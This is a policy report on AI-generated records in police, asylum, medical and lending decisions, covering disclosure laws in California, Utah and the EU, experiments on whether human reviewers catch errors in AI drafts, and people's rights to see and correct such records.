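California's SB 524, a law on police reports enacted on 10 October 2025, combines several of these measures (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025). Some tools draft an officer's report from body-worn camera audio or video, and the officer then edits and signs it. Police agencies had to adopt a policy on such reports by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*.

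The text in AGORA's *California SB 524 (AI Use by Law Enforcement)* sets four main requirements:

- **Label.** The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence".
- **Signature.** The officer must verify that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
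- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage, if any, it worked from.

Suppose a police report says that a driver "reached towards the glove box" before an officer drew his gun. From the label alone, the driver's lawyer can learn only that AI may have written the sentence. The officer could reply that he remembers the movement and wrote it himself. If the lawyer gets the first draft, she can see whether the sentence was there before he edited it, and the audit trail identifies the footage that would show whether the driver moved.

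The digital rights group EFF, which campaigned for the law, values the draft because it lets judges and defence lawyers separate the officer's words from the AI's. EFF argues that police report tools otherwise obscure the difference, which makes it hard to tell whether an officer is lying about who wrote what. That is a good reason to keep the draft, but the law doesn't give the defence a right to see it, so the lawyer would have to obtain it under other rules. The law also doesn't require the agency to keep the footage for as long as the report, so the audit trail could refer to a recording that no longer exists.

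Stored drafts can also show whether officers review their reports. A single unchanged draft doesn't prove that an officer skipped the review, since the draft may have been accurate. But if 5% of drafts need correcting, the chance that 100 in a row need no correction is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an officer who files 100 in a row unchanged has almost certainly signed something false. The law requires agencies to keep the records they would need to find this pattern, but doesn't require them to look for it.

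The law's definition of AI is narrow and aimed at systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It may not cover an officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and asks for a report, although the risk of invented details is much the same.

Utah's law, which took effect on 7 May 2025, has a wider scope but requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers police reports and other law enforcement records made with any generative AI, so it would apply to an officer who uses a chatbot. The record must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that he "has read and reviewed" it for accuracy. Unlike a California officer, he doesn't have to certify that the facts are true. The agency doesn't have to name the program, keep the first draft or identify the footage. A defence lawyer in Utah therefore learns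 that a report contains AI-written text, but the law gives her no way to find out which parts AI wrote.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill to amend Utah's law, would have made agencies publish their AI policies. FastDemocracy's tracking page for the bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), shows that the Senate passed it 28–0 in February but shows no vote for it in the House.

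### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026. It was written mainly to prevent deception and misinformation, so it is poorly suited to case files. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it applies.

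Developers must add a machine-readable mark to text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and provide a way to detect it. An AI-written summary needs a mark because summarising changes the content. Transcripts, translations and outputs as short as a credit score don't need one. So if a tool transcribes an interview, translates it, summarises it and rates the applicant 43 out of 100, only the summary must be marked, although an error in any of the four outputs could decide the case. Some internal business material is exempt, but only if it is strictly technical, which a summary of someone's life is unlikely to be.

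The mark is for software to read, so an official reading the summary on paper or on an ordinary screen may not see it. A mark stored in the file's metadata is lost when someone copies the text into a case management system. Developers of tools already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add marks, according to the law firm William Fry in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

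A deployer must add a *visible* label to text only when it publishes the text to inform the public about a matter of public interest. A newspaper's AI-written summary of a council decision needs a label unless an editor has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission excludes private correspondence and an organisation's internal documents, so a council doesn't have to label its AI-written summary of a disabled woman's care needs, even though she could lose some of her care because of it.

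Under a separate rule for chatbots, if a recruitment firm uses one to interview candidates, the chatbot's developer must make sure the candidates know they are talking to AI. The rule doesn't apply if a person conducts the interview and AI analyses it afterwards, because the candidate never interacts with the system.

Article 50 also has exceptions for AI that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. A European police force may therefore be able to use a report-writing tool without the marks, while a Californian force would need a prominent label.

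### Telling the affected person

Article 26(11) comes closer to what an applicant needs. It requires deployers of high-risk AI systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The European Commission treats this duty as separate from Article 50, although an organisation may put both kinds of information in one notice.

This duty doesn't yet apply to most consequential decisions. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and migration from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review adds that the delay also covers credit assessment and law enforcement. A loan applicant today can't yet rely on Article 26(11), but she may have rights under data protection law, which still requires organisations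 to give people some information about how their data is used.

The duty will also leave gaps once it applies. It requires an organisation to tell a person that an AI system is being used on her, but not that a particular page in her file was generated by AI. An organisation could meet it with a notice reading "We use AI to help assess applications", which would not show an asylum claimant whether the summary mentions the second threat against her. If the summarising tool doesn't count as high-risk, the organisation won't owe her even that notice.

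To correct a mistake in the record, asylum claimants need a copy of it, access to the recording or transcript, and a chance to respond before the official decides. The Home Office currently doesn't tell them that AI is summarising their cases, so they can't ask for any of these. Telling claimants that the model was trained partly on synthetic data would help them much less, because they can't test it. A regulator or outside researcher could do more with that information.

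### Does a label change what people do?

Officials who use the Home Office's summarisation tool know that AI writes the summaries, yet they sent only seven error reports in four months, far fewer than one would expect from the department's own checks. Knowing the origin wasn't enough to get most of the errors reported. It may still have had some effect, but we can't tell without a comparison group of officials who thought a colleague had written the summaries.

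A label may also make people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors. Suppose an official receives 100 summaries, 15 of them faulty, and a label makes her distrust a fifth of them at random. She will set aside 20 summaries, of which about three are faulty and 17 are sound. Researchers who surveyed her might take her reduced trust in AI as a sign that the label worked, but about 12 faulty summaries would still get through. To tell the faulty summaries from the sound ones, she needs the source material.

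Labels also lose their effect when people see them too often. The European Commission warns chatbot developers about "banner blindness", and says it is not enough for a website to give a general notice that its services use AI. An official who sees the same warning on every summary, every day, has even more chances to stop noticing it.

A department could measure these effects by planting known errors in summaries of old cases and giving the summaries to four groups of officials. The first group would see plain summaries, the second would also see a label, the third would get links to the transcript instead, and the fourth would get both. The department would count how many planted errors each group found and how many true statements it wrongly rejected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors found, the department would need about 350 planted errors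 per group, or more if each official reviewed several errors. That is a modest effort for a department whose tool handles thousands of cases a month. Neither the California law nor the Utah law requires police agencies to test their labels this way.

Critics could object that a label mainly protects the organisation that adds it. Once a summary carries a warning, the organisation can blame the official who relied on it, even if she had no realistic way to check it. The objection is strongest where the reader didn't witness the events and has no links to the source. If an asylum official had to sign that a summary without transcript references was accurate, she would have to read 50 pages of transcript or sign without knowing whether the summary was right.

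The objection is weaker against California's police law. The officer was usually at the scene, he can watch the footage, and others can later compare his report with the first draft. It is reasonable to hold him responsible for a statement he could have checked, if his agency gives him time to do so. Utah also makes the officer certify his review, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the draft, so a supervisor is much less likely to discover that he signed without reading.

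## Does human review catch errors in generated data?

*Human review* here means a person checking a generated record or a proposed decision, whether or not the check meets the legal test of meaningful involvement. It catches some errors, but reviewers often miss mistakes they have the knowledge to spot. In an experiment with AI-written messages to patients, only five to seven of 20 doctors properly corrected the errors researchers had planted.

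The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures don't measure how many errors the checks found.

### What a reviewer has to do

Take the asylum summary that leaves out the second threat against the claimant. To catch the error, an official needs a reason to doubt the summary, access to the transcript, the ability to recognise that the second threat matters, and the time and authority to act on it. If officials manage each of these steps 80% of the time, given that they managed the earlier ones, they will catch only

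0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

or 41% of such errors.

An official who sees only the summary will usually not notice its errors. She may spot a contradiction, such as a claimant who leaves the country in March and is arrested at home in May, but not an omission or a plausible invented detail.

Even when the evidence is available, reviewers may not look at it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine didn't flag a problem. Staying alert is also harder when errors are rare. If 9% of summaries are flawed, a reviewer reads about ten sound ones for every flawed one.

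The Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together data protection authorities from around the world, said in *Human oversight of automated decisions* (2025) that a reviewer needs access to all the information relevant to the decision. The reviewer also has to understand that information. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives the example of software that looks for disease in MRI scans, which perhaps only a radiologist could check.

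Doctors and social workers who let AI write their notes may also find it harder to check them from memory. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves, and the US health research agency AHRQ warns that clinicians who use AI this way may recall less about their patients.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to act. The EDPS points out that people won't override a system if they expect their employer to punish them for it. An official with a daily target has a similar problem if every summary she questions puts her further behind.

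### Doctors checking AI-written text

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the patient message experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

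According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not deal adequately with the errors, a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. So in about three cases in ten, a doctor edited a faulty draft without fixing the error. Yet 75% of the doctors thought the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Errors may be rarer in everyday use than in this experiment, which could reduce vigilance further. But doctors may take more care with real patients they know. Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to give a precise catch rate for medicine, let alone for asylum or social care.

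*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small et al.) describes an experiment with longer documents at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Ten junior doctors spent ten minutes reading a patient's records, then had three minutes to edit each of two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by AI. They didn't know which was which. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions.

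The junior doctors made over 20% fewer edits to the AI summaries. The senior doctors rated the two kinds of edited summary about equal in overall quality and found the AI ones more complete. But Small and colleagues report that the edited AI summaries contained more *confabulations*, or unsupported statements, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the confabulations were minor, and many involved awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

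The junior doctors didn't know which summaries AI had written, so trust in AI can't explain why they edited the AI summaries less. The AI text may have read well enough that they saw little to change. The extra confabulations are harder to interpret, since the AI drafts may have started with more of them. Either way, three minutes of editing by a doctor who had just read the records didn't remove them all.

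Training reviewers may help, but it doesn't solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Doctors randomly assigned to receive suggestions with serious planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The EDPS cites research suggesting that experiencing a system's failures during training helps.

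### Recruiters and lenders given biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racially biased hiring advice. The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and the résumés of five men and choose three of them. Two of the candidates were white, two were from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was not qualified for the job.

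Without AI advice, participants chose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI system recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was more moderate, based on that of real language models, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. In some conditions, even people who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it.

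Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by 13%. But none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the finding is promising at most.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice wasn't an obvious mistake. Participants also had only four minutes and little information besides the advice. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people catch plain errors. But the bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of decisions, so the experiment, like Rickman's study of care summaries, suggests that someone who reviews one case at a time is unlikely to notice a slight bias.

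The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at these tasks. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to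 discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. Those working without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the biased AI turned it into a preference for men. The biased AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

However, the professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow a machine) rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI every time. That advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on.

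People followed AI advice to different degrees in the two experiments. The professionals could see real differences between applicants and had money at stake, while the online participants had to choose quickly between nearly equal options. But in both experiments, biased advice shifted decisions toward the bias, and an explicit warning didn't prevent this. So a reviewer can disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias.

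Thirteen of the European professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Telling reviewers to use their judgement may achieve little if they believe their employer wants them to follow the tool.

### Where review has helped

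In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of child neglect and abuse see a computer-generated score predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Researchers who evaluated the tool found that staff overrode many of its errors, likely in part because they had information the score lacked, such as what the caller had told them.

The specialists who rejected 9% of the summaries in the Home Office pilot also caught some errors, though nobody knows how many they missed.

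In both cases the reviewers had evidence besides the AI's output. That doesn't guarantee they will catch errors, since the NYU doctors had also read the records and still missed some. But it gives them a chance, which an official with only a summary doesn't have.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

The Allegheny result appears in the best-known critique of human oversight, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies cause harm by treating that oversight as effective.

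Green cites research showing that people struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

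Green thinks human reviewers miss errors partly because of the task they are given. Governments adopt an algorithm because it is supposed to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when its predictions are wrong.

False reassurance does harm because lawmakers and courts that believe a person will catch the errors may accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

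Oversight rules can also shift blame for a system's errors to the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the technology hadn't failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly, but holds the police chief and the technology companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

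The Home Office could likewise blame an official who relied on a faulty summary by pointing to its rule that she must read all the evidence. That would be fair only if the department had measured how long the reading takes and given her that much time.

Green's argument applies less well to some generated records than to the risk scores he mostly discusses, which predict a defendant's future and can't be checked when the judge reads them. An official can check the transcript to see whether a claimant said that police beat her, and looking up one statement is easier than writing the whole summary. Green's argument still applies to omissions, though, because finding them means doing most of the work that the tool was supposed to save.

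### Replies from defenders of oversight

The EDPS agrees with much of this. Its 2025 paper cites Green and accepts that oversight can't repair an unreliable system or one that violates people's rights. It says organisations should investigate the causes of a failure instead of blaming the employee closest to it. But it treats human oversight as one useful safeguard among several, and argues that organisations can improve it by giving reviewers information, time, training and real authority.

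The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much review can improve. Green calls this an open question but doubts that training and design can fully fix the problem. The EDPS is more hopeful, though many of its recommendations are based on research into aviation, security screening and other work unlike reading case files.

Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, defends human oversight provided that organisations assess the reviewers as well as the software. She notes that the GDPR requires meaningful human intervention in some cases but sets no standard for its quality. She wants organisations' existing impact assessments to cover reviewers' qualifications and performance. Her proposal is a good answer to Green if organisations adopt it, because a department that measured what share of errors its reviewers caught would find it harder to offer false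 reassurance.

The EDPS also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to build distrust into the system. An organisation would have to justify using the tool, rotate its reviewers, involve several people in oversight, and publish the results of tests on how well the oversight works. People could challenge it in court. Laux acknowledges that this would not guarantee safe systems.

Other defenders of human review value it for reasons besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. In a study of lending, the German research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge of a loan or asylum decision, but they don't show that the reviewer will notice a mistake in the file.

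The EDPS has since made its position stricter. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, says that a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly or avoid harm shouldn't go live until its owners have fixed it. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", but a department that relies on officials to catch nine bad summaries in every hundred would have to justify using the system.

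### Comparing ways to organise review

To compare designs, suppose 90 of 1,000 summaries are flawed. If officials catch 90% of the flawed ones, nine stay in use. If they catch 60%, 36 do. If they catch only about 30%, as the doctors did in the patient-message experiment, about 63 do.

Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing it. The EDPS notes that some hospitals already ask radiologists to do this. The approach suits scores, since a lender can assess an application before opening the score, but it suits summaries badly because an official who has read the transcript and formed a view no longer needs one. A department could instead have officials handle a random tenth of cases without the tool. In the Home Office pilot, where the tool saved 23 minutes a case, this would have reduced the average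 saving by 2.3 minutes. It would also keep officials in practice and give the department decisions to compare with those made using the tool.

**Links to source passages.** After the editing experiment, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to its source, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. In a Stanford pilot of a tool with source citations, epocrates reports, missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and invented content at 2%. Some of the missing information was in records the tool didn't use, or arrived after it had written the draft. The pilot had no comparison group without links, so it can't show that links reduced errors. But its results are consistent with links making invented content easy to find and doing little about omissions.

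**Planted errors.** Airport security systems sometimes insert a fictional weapon into an X-ray image to see whether the screener notices, and then tell her whether she was right. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, provided that they don't affect anyone's case. It gives no figures for how much they improve attention, and spotting a gun differs from spotting a missing threat. Their main advantage is that they measure the catch rate. If officials find 60 of 100 planted errors and also flag 54 genuinely flawed summaries, a department can estimate the total number of flawed summaries as

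54 ÷ 0.60 = 90,

which leaves 36 that nobody caught. With 100 planted errors, the margin on the 60% is nearly 10 percentage points. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. A department that planted only obvious inventions would overestimate its officials' catch rate.

**A second reviewer.** The EDPS checklist recommends that at least two people independently oversee decisions with serious effects. This can help a lot if they miss different errors. If each reviewer catches 60% of the 90 flawed summaries, and their misses are unrelated, about 14 get past both. But suppose 30 of the 90 contain only omissions, which neither reviewer can detect because both see only the summary. If each catches 90% of the other 60, each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss about 31. The second reviewer would add much more by reading the transcript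 and listing the important facts before opening the summary.

**Protected time.** The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. Its checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. The hiring and hospital experiments both imposed tight time limits, but neither compared them with longer ones, so they don't show how many more errors people would catch with more time. An official with 50 pages to read clearly needs more time, but it won't help if she doesn't open the transcript.

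**Monitoring override rates.** Counting how often reviewers reject a system's output is cheap, but a low rate alone proves nothing. The rate is

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of outputs that are flawed, c is the share of flawed outputs that reviewers reject, and f is the share of sound outputs that they wrongly reject. If 20 of 1,000 summaries are flawed and officials reject exactly those, the override rate is 2%. If 90 are flawed and officials reject only 20 of them, it is also 2%, but 70 bad summaries remain in use.

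An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about how independent the police's judgement was. Answering them would require knowing how often the system was wrong and whether the police disagreed with it in those cases.

Edit rates are also a weak measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot of AI-written medical notes at the University of California, Davis, in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without edits. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes, as with the unedited police reports. A doctor can also edit a draft and leave the error in, as the patient-message experiment showed.

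A high override rate can mislead too. Suppose officials reject 30 of the 90 flawed summaries along with 120 sound ones. Their 15% override rate makes them look vigilant, but they have let 60 flawed summaries through and wasted time on 120 sound ones. Regulators therefore shouldn't set a target for the override rate. The EDPS checklist sensibly pairs override frequency with the error detection rate, which a department can measure by planting errors or by having a random sample checked independently.

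Of these designs, judging first has the most direct experimental support but is practical mainly for scores. For summaries, the best option is probably to use both links and planted errors, and to have someone read the transcript before the summary in a sample of cases. Nobody has tested that combination on officials making real decisions.

### When checking uses up the time saved

Checking has cancelled much of the time saved in some uses. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes an NYU study in which AI drafts cut about 20 seconds from the time clinicians took to answer a patient's message. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing drafts could offset the gain. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health spent longer reading messages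 when they had AI drafts and no less time replying. *MedAgentBrief* reports that five of the seven doctors in the Stanford pilot saved up to 2.9 minutes per summary, while the other two took up to 1.5 minutes longer.

The same trade-off applies to the illustrative batch of 1,000 asylum summaries. The table below assumes that each summary saves 23 minutes before any extra checking, the saving found in the Home Office pilot. The checking times and catch rates are invented, and the first row assumes for simplicity that officials catch no errors without an added check.

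| Added check | Minutes per summary | Flawed summaries caught | Left in use | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 | 383 hours |
| Quick look at doubtful statements | 5 | 54 (60%) | 36 | 300 hours |
| Careful comparison with the transcript | 15 | 81 (90%) | 9 | 133 hours |

Under these assumptions, the careful check takes 167 hours longer than the quick one and catches 27 more flawed summaries, or about six extra hours for each one. The extra time could be worthwhile if a flawed summary might send someone back to a country where she is in danger, but it would not be for the minutes of a routine meeting.

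The tool saves no time if checking takes 23 minutes, which is 69 seconds per statement for a summary with 20 statements. If links let an official check each statement in 30 seconds, she spends ten minutes checking and saves 13. If she has to search the transcript and needs 75 seconds per statement, she spends 25 minutes and would have been quicker without the tool.

To find omissions as well, she must read the whole transcript, which took officials in the pilot about 72 minutes without the tool. If she reads it just as carefully and also spends three minutes on the summary, the tool adds three minutes per case, or 50 hours over the whole batch. The summary might help her read faster, but it would save time only if it shortened her reading by more than three minutes.

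The pilot's 23-minute figure may overstate the time saved. It came from caseworkers' logs, which presumably didn't include the time specialists spent screening each summary beforehand. If screening took 23 minutes or more per summary, the pilot saved no staff time overall.

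## How can an affected person see, correct and challenge generated data?

In the UK and the EU, people can usually get a copy of a generated record about them and have false facts in it corrected. Getting a new decision is harder, because correcting a record doesn't reverse what an organisation has already done with it. The rights to access and correction also don't help much if the fault lies in the data used to train the system.

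### A refused loan

Suppose a warehouse worker phones a UK lender to apply for £6,000. She tells the adviser that she has stopped working nights. An AI tool summarises the call, writing "Applicant has stopped working" and adding that she "seemed evasive about her outgoings". The lender's system uses this summary to estimate a 22% chance that she will miss payments. The lender turns her down in a letter that mentions only its "lending criteria". She has to get through five steps to put this right.

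| Step | What she needs | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect an error | A reason for the refusal | She assumes that her income was too low |
| See the summary | A request broad enough to cover it | The lender sends only her application form |
| Prove the error | Payslips or the call recording | The lender has deleted the recording, and she has no other proof |
| Correct every copy | A list of where the summary went | The lender corrects the summary but not the score |
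| Get a new decision | A right to a review, or a willing lender | A person made the decision, and the lender won't reopen it |

### Asking for the record

Article 15 of the UK GDPR, like its EU counterpart, gives her a right to a copy of the personal data the lender holds about her. The request is normally free, and the lender normally has a month to reply. She doesn't have to give a reason or know that AI wrote any of the data. The ICO's guidance on individual rights in AI systems generally applies the same rights to a system's output about a person as to the facts that went into it.

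The wording of her request matters, because UK organisations only have to make a reasonable and proportionate search. If she asks for "my application", she may get only the form. She would do better to ask for the recording, any transcript, summary, note or score made from it, and the names of everyone who received them. If an outside company runs the AI tool for the lender, the lender must still answer, and the ICO says the lender's contract must require the company to help.

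An asylum claimant can ask for the summary of her interview in the same way. But the Home Office can withhold data if disclosing it would prejudice immigration control, and the official may decide her claim before the month is up.

### Facts, opinions and predictions

"Applicant has stopped working" is a false statement of fact, and Article 16 gives her the right to have it corrected. Her payslips would prove that she has a job. The recording would also show how the mistake arose, and the lender needs to know that if the tool is making similar mistakes about other people.

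Article 16 also lets people complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement, where the purpose of the record calls for it. This could help the asylum claimant whose summary leaves out the second threat. She has to show only that the summary lacks something the decision depends on, not that any sentence in it is false.

The remark about evasiveness is harder to correct, because she can't prove how she seemed to somebody else. If the adviser thought she was evasive, the lender can reasonably keep the remark, label it as his opinion and add her reply. But if the AI tool made it up, the summary attributes to the adviser an opinion he never held. This is a factual error, which he could confirm if the lender asked him soon enough.

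The 22% is a prediction. According to the ICO, a prediction isn't inaccurate if the organisation treats it as a prediction and not as a statement of fact, so the right to rectification doesn't apply. She can still correct the information used to make it and ask the lender to run the system again. If the estimate falls to 6%, the false fact is probably why the lender refused her. If it only falls to 21%, the lender refused her for some other reason, and correcting the summary won't help her borrow.

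She could also argue that the system is a poor guide to people like her. The ICO says such a challenge might succeed if her circumstances are very different from those of the people in the training data, or if the designers made a questionable choice, such as treating everyone aged 20 to 39 alike. The ICO also tells organisations that they may have to overturn many of the decisions people challenge.

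### Keeping the evidence and tracing copies

Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data but sets no general minimum. A lender could delete its recordings as soon as it has the summaries, and a customer who disputes a summary would then have only her memory as evidence. She should therefore ask the lender in her first letter to keep the recording. Article 18 lets her require the lender to keep it if she needs it for a legal claim. It also lets her restrict the use of the disputed summary while the lender checks it.

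A correction can also destroy evidence. If the lender overwrites the summary, nobody will be able to see later why it refused her. It is better to put the corrected version in her file and keep the original, marked as wrong and inaccessible to anyone making decisions.

By the time she complains, the mistake may have spread to her score, her customer profile, a second AI summary based on the first, and the files of the broker who introduced her. Article 19 requires the lender to tell outside recipients, such as the broker, about the correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The lender must also tell her who those recipients are if she asks.

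The lender has to find its own copies, and the second summary may be the hardest to trace. If it describes her as "currently unemployed", a search for "stopped working" will miss it. The lender could find it reliably if every generated record included a reference to its source material, because staff could then list everything made from the faulty summary.

### The four UK safeguards

If the lender's system refused her without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives her four more protections. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft chapter of its guidance, explains each of them:

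- **Information.** The lender must explain its decision about her, which means more than repeating its privacy notice. For a loan, she might need to know what data it used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.
- **Representations.** She can give her side and supply anything the lender missed, such as her payslips.
- **Human intervention.** She can have someone with the authority to change the decision review it. Routine spot checks don't count, because she has to be able to start the review herself.
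- **Contest.** She can challenge the decision, and the lender must tell her how.

The ICO expects people to use the last three together. The lender must act within a month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex and it explains the delay.

The information may help her most, because it can reveal the mistake before she asks for anything. If the refusal letter lists "not in employment" as a risk factor, she will see at once that it is wrong. But Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that, according to the ICO, many employers give candidates no clear information about automated decisions and don't consistently let candidates challenge them.

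The ICO accepts that telling candidates too much about a tool's logic could let them "game the system", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The concern is fair for scoring rules, but it is a weak reason to hide the facts the tool has recorded. If the tool wrongly lists a candidate as unemployed, showing her that record lets her correct it without helping her cheat.

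The draft doesn't clearly require the reviewer to check the source material, and its test of human involvement has the same gap. Under the draft, organisations should provide "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used, which here could mean only the summary. The worker can avoid this problem by submitting the recording herself, because reviewers should also consider any evidence the person supplies.

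The four safeguards are already law, but the guidance on them is not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new guidance is ready, and says the new guidance will feed into the statutory code of practice. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) was still previewing that code, and reported that a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO.

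### If a person made the decision

If a loan officer had read the summary, considered the application properly and refused it, the worker could still see her data and have it corrected. But none of the four safeguards would apply, so she couldn't use Article 22C to make the lender reconsider the loan.

An affected person may have other options. A consumer in a dispute with a financial firm could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and an asylum claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal. A rejected job candidate often has no similar option unless she can show discrimination.

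### Explanations under EU law

The EU's highest court has ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated assessment. The case came from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

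The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment in C-203/22. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

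A good explanation of this kind for the warehouse worker might be: "We recorded you as not working. If we had recorded you as employed, we would have approved the loan." She would learn what the mistake was and that it had decided the outcome, neither of which she could learn from a general description of credit scoring.

Companies also can't refuse to explain merely by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU added that national law can't automatically deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. These rules help customers, but few will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

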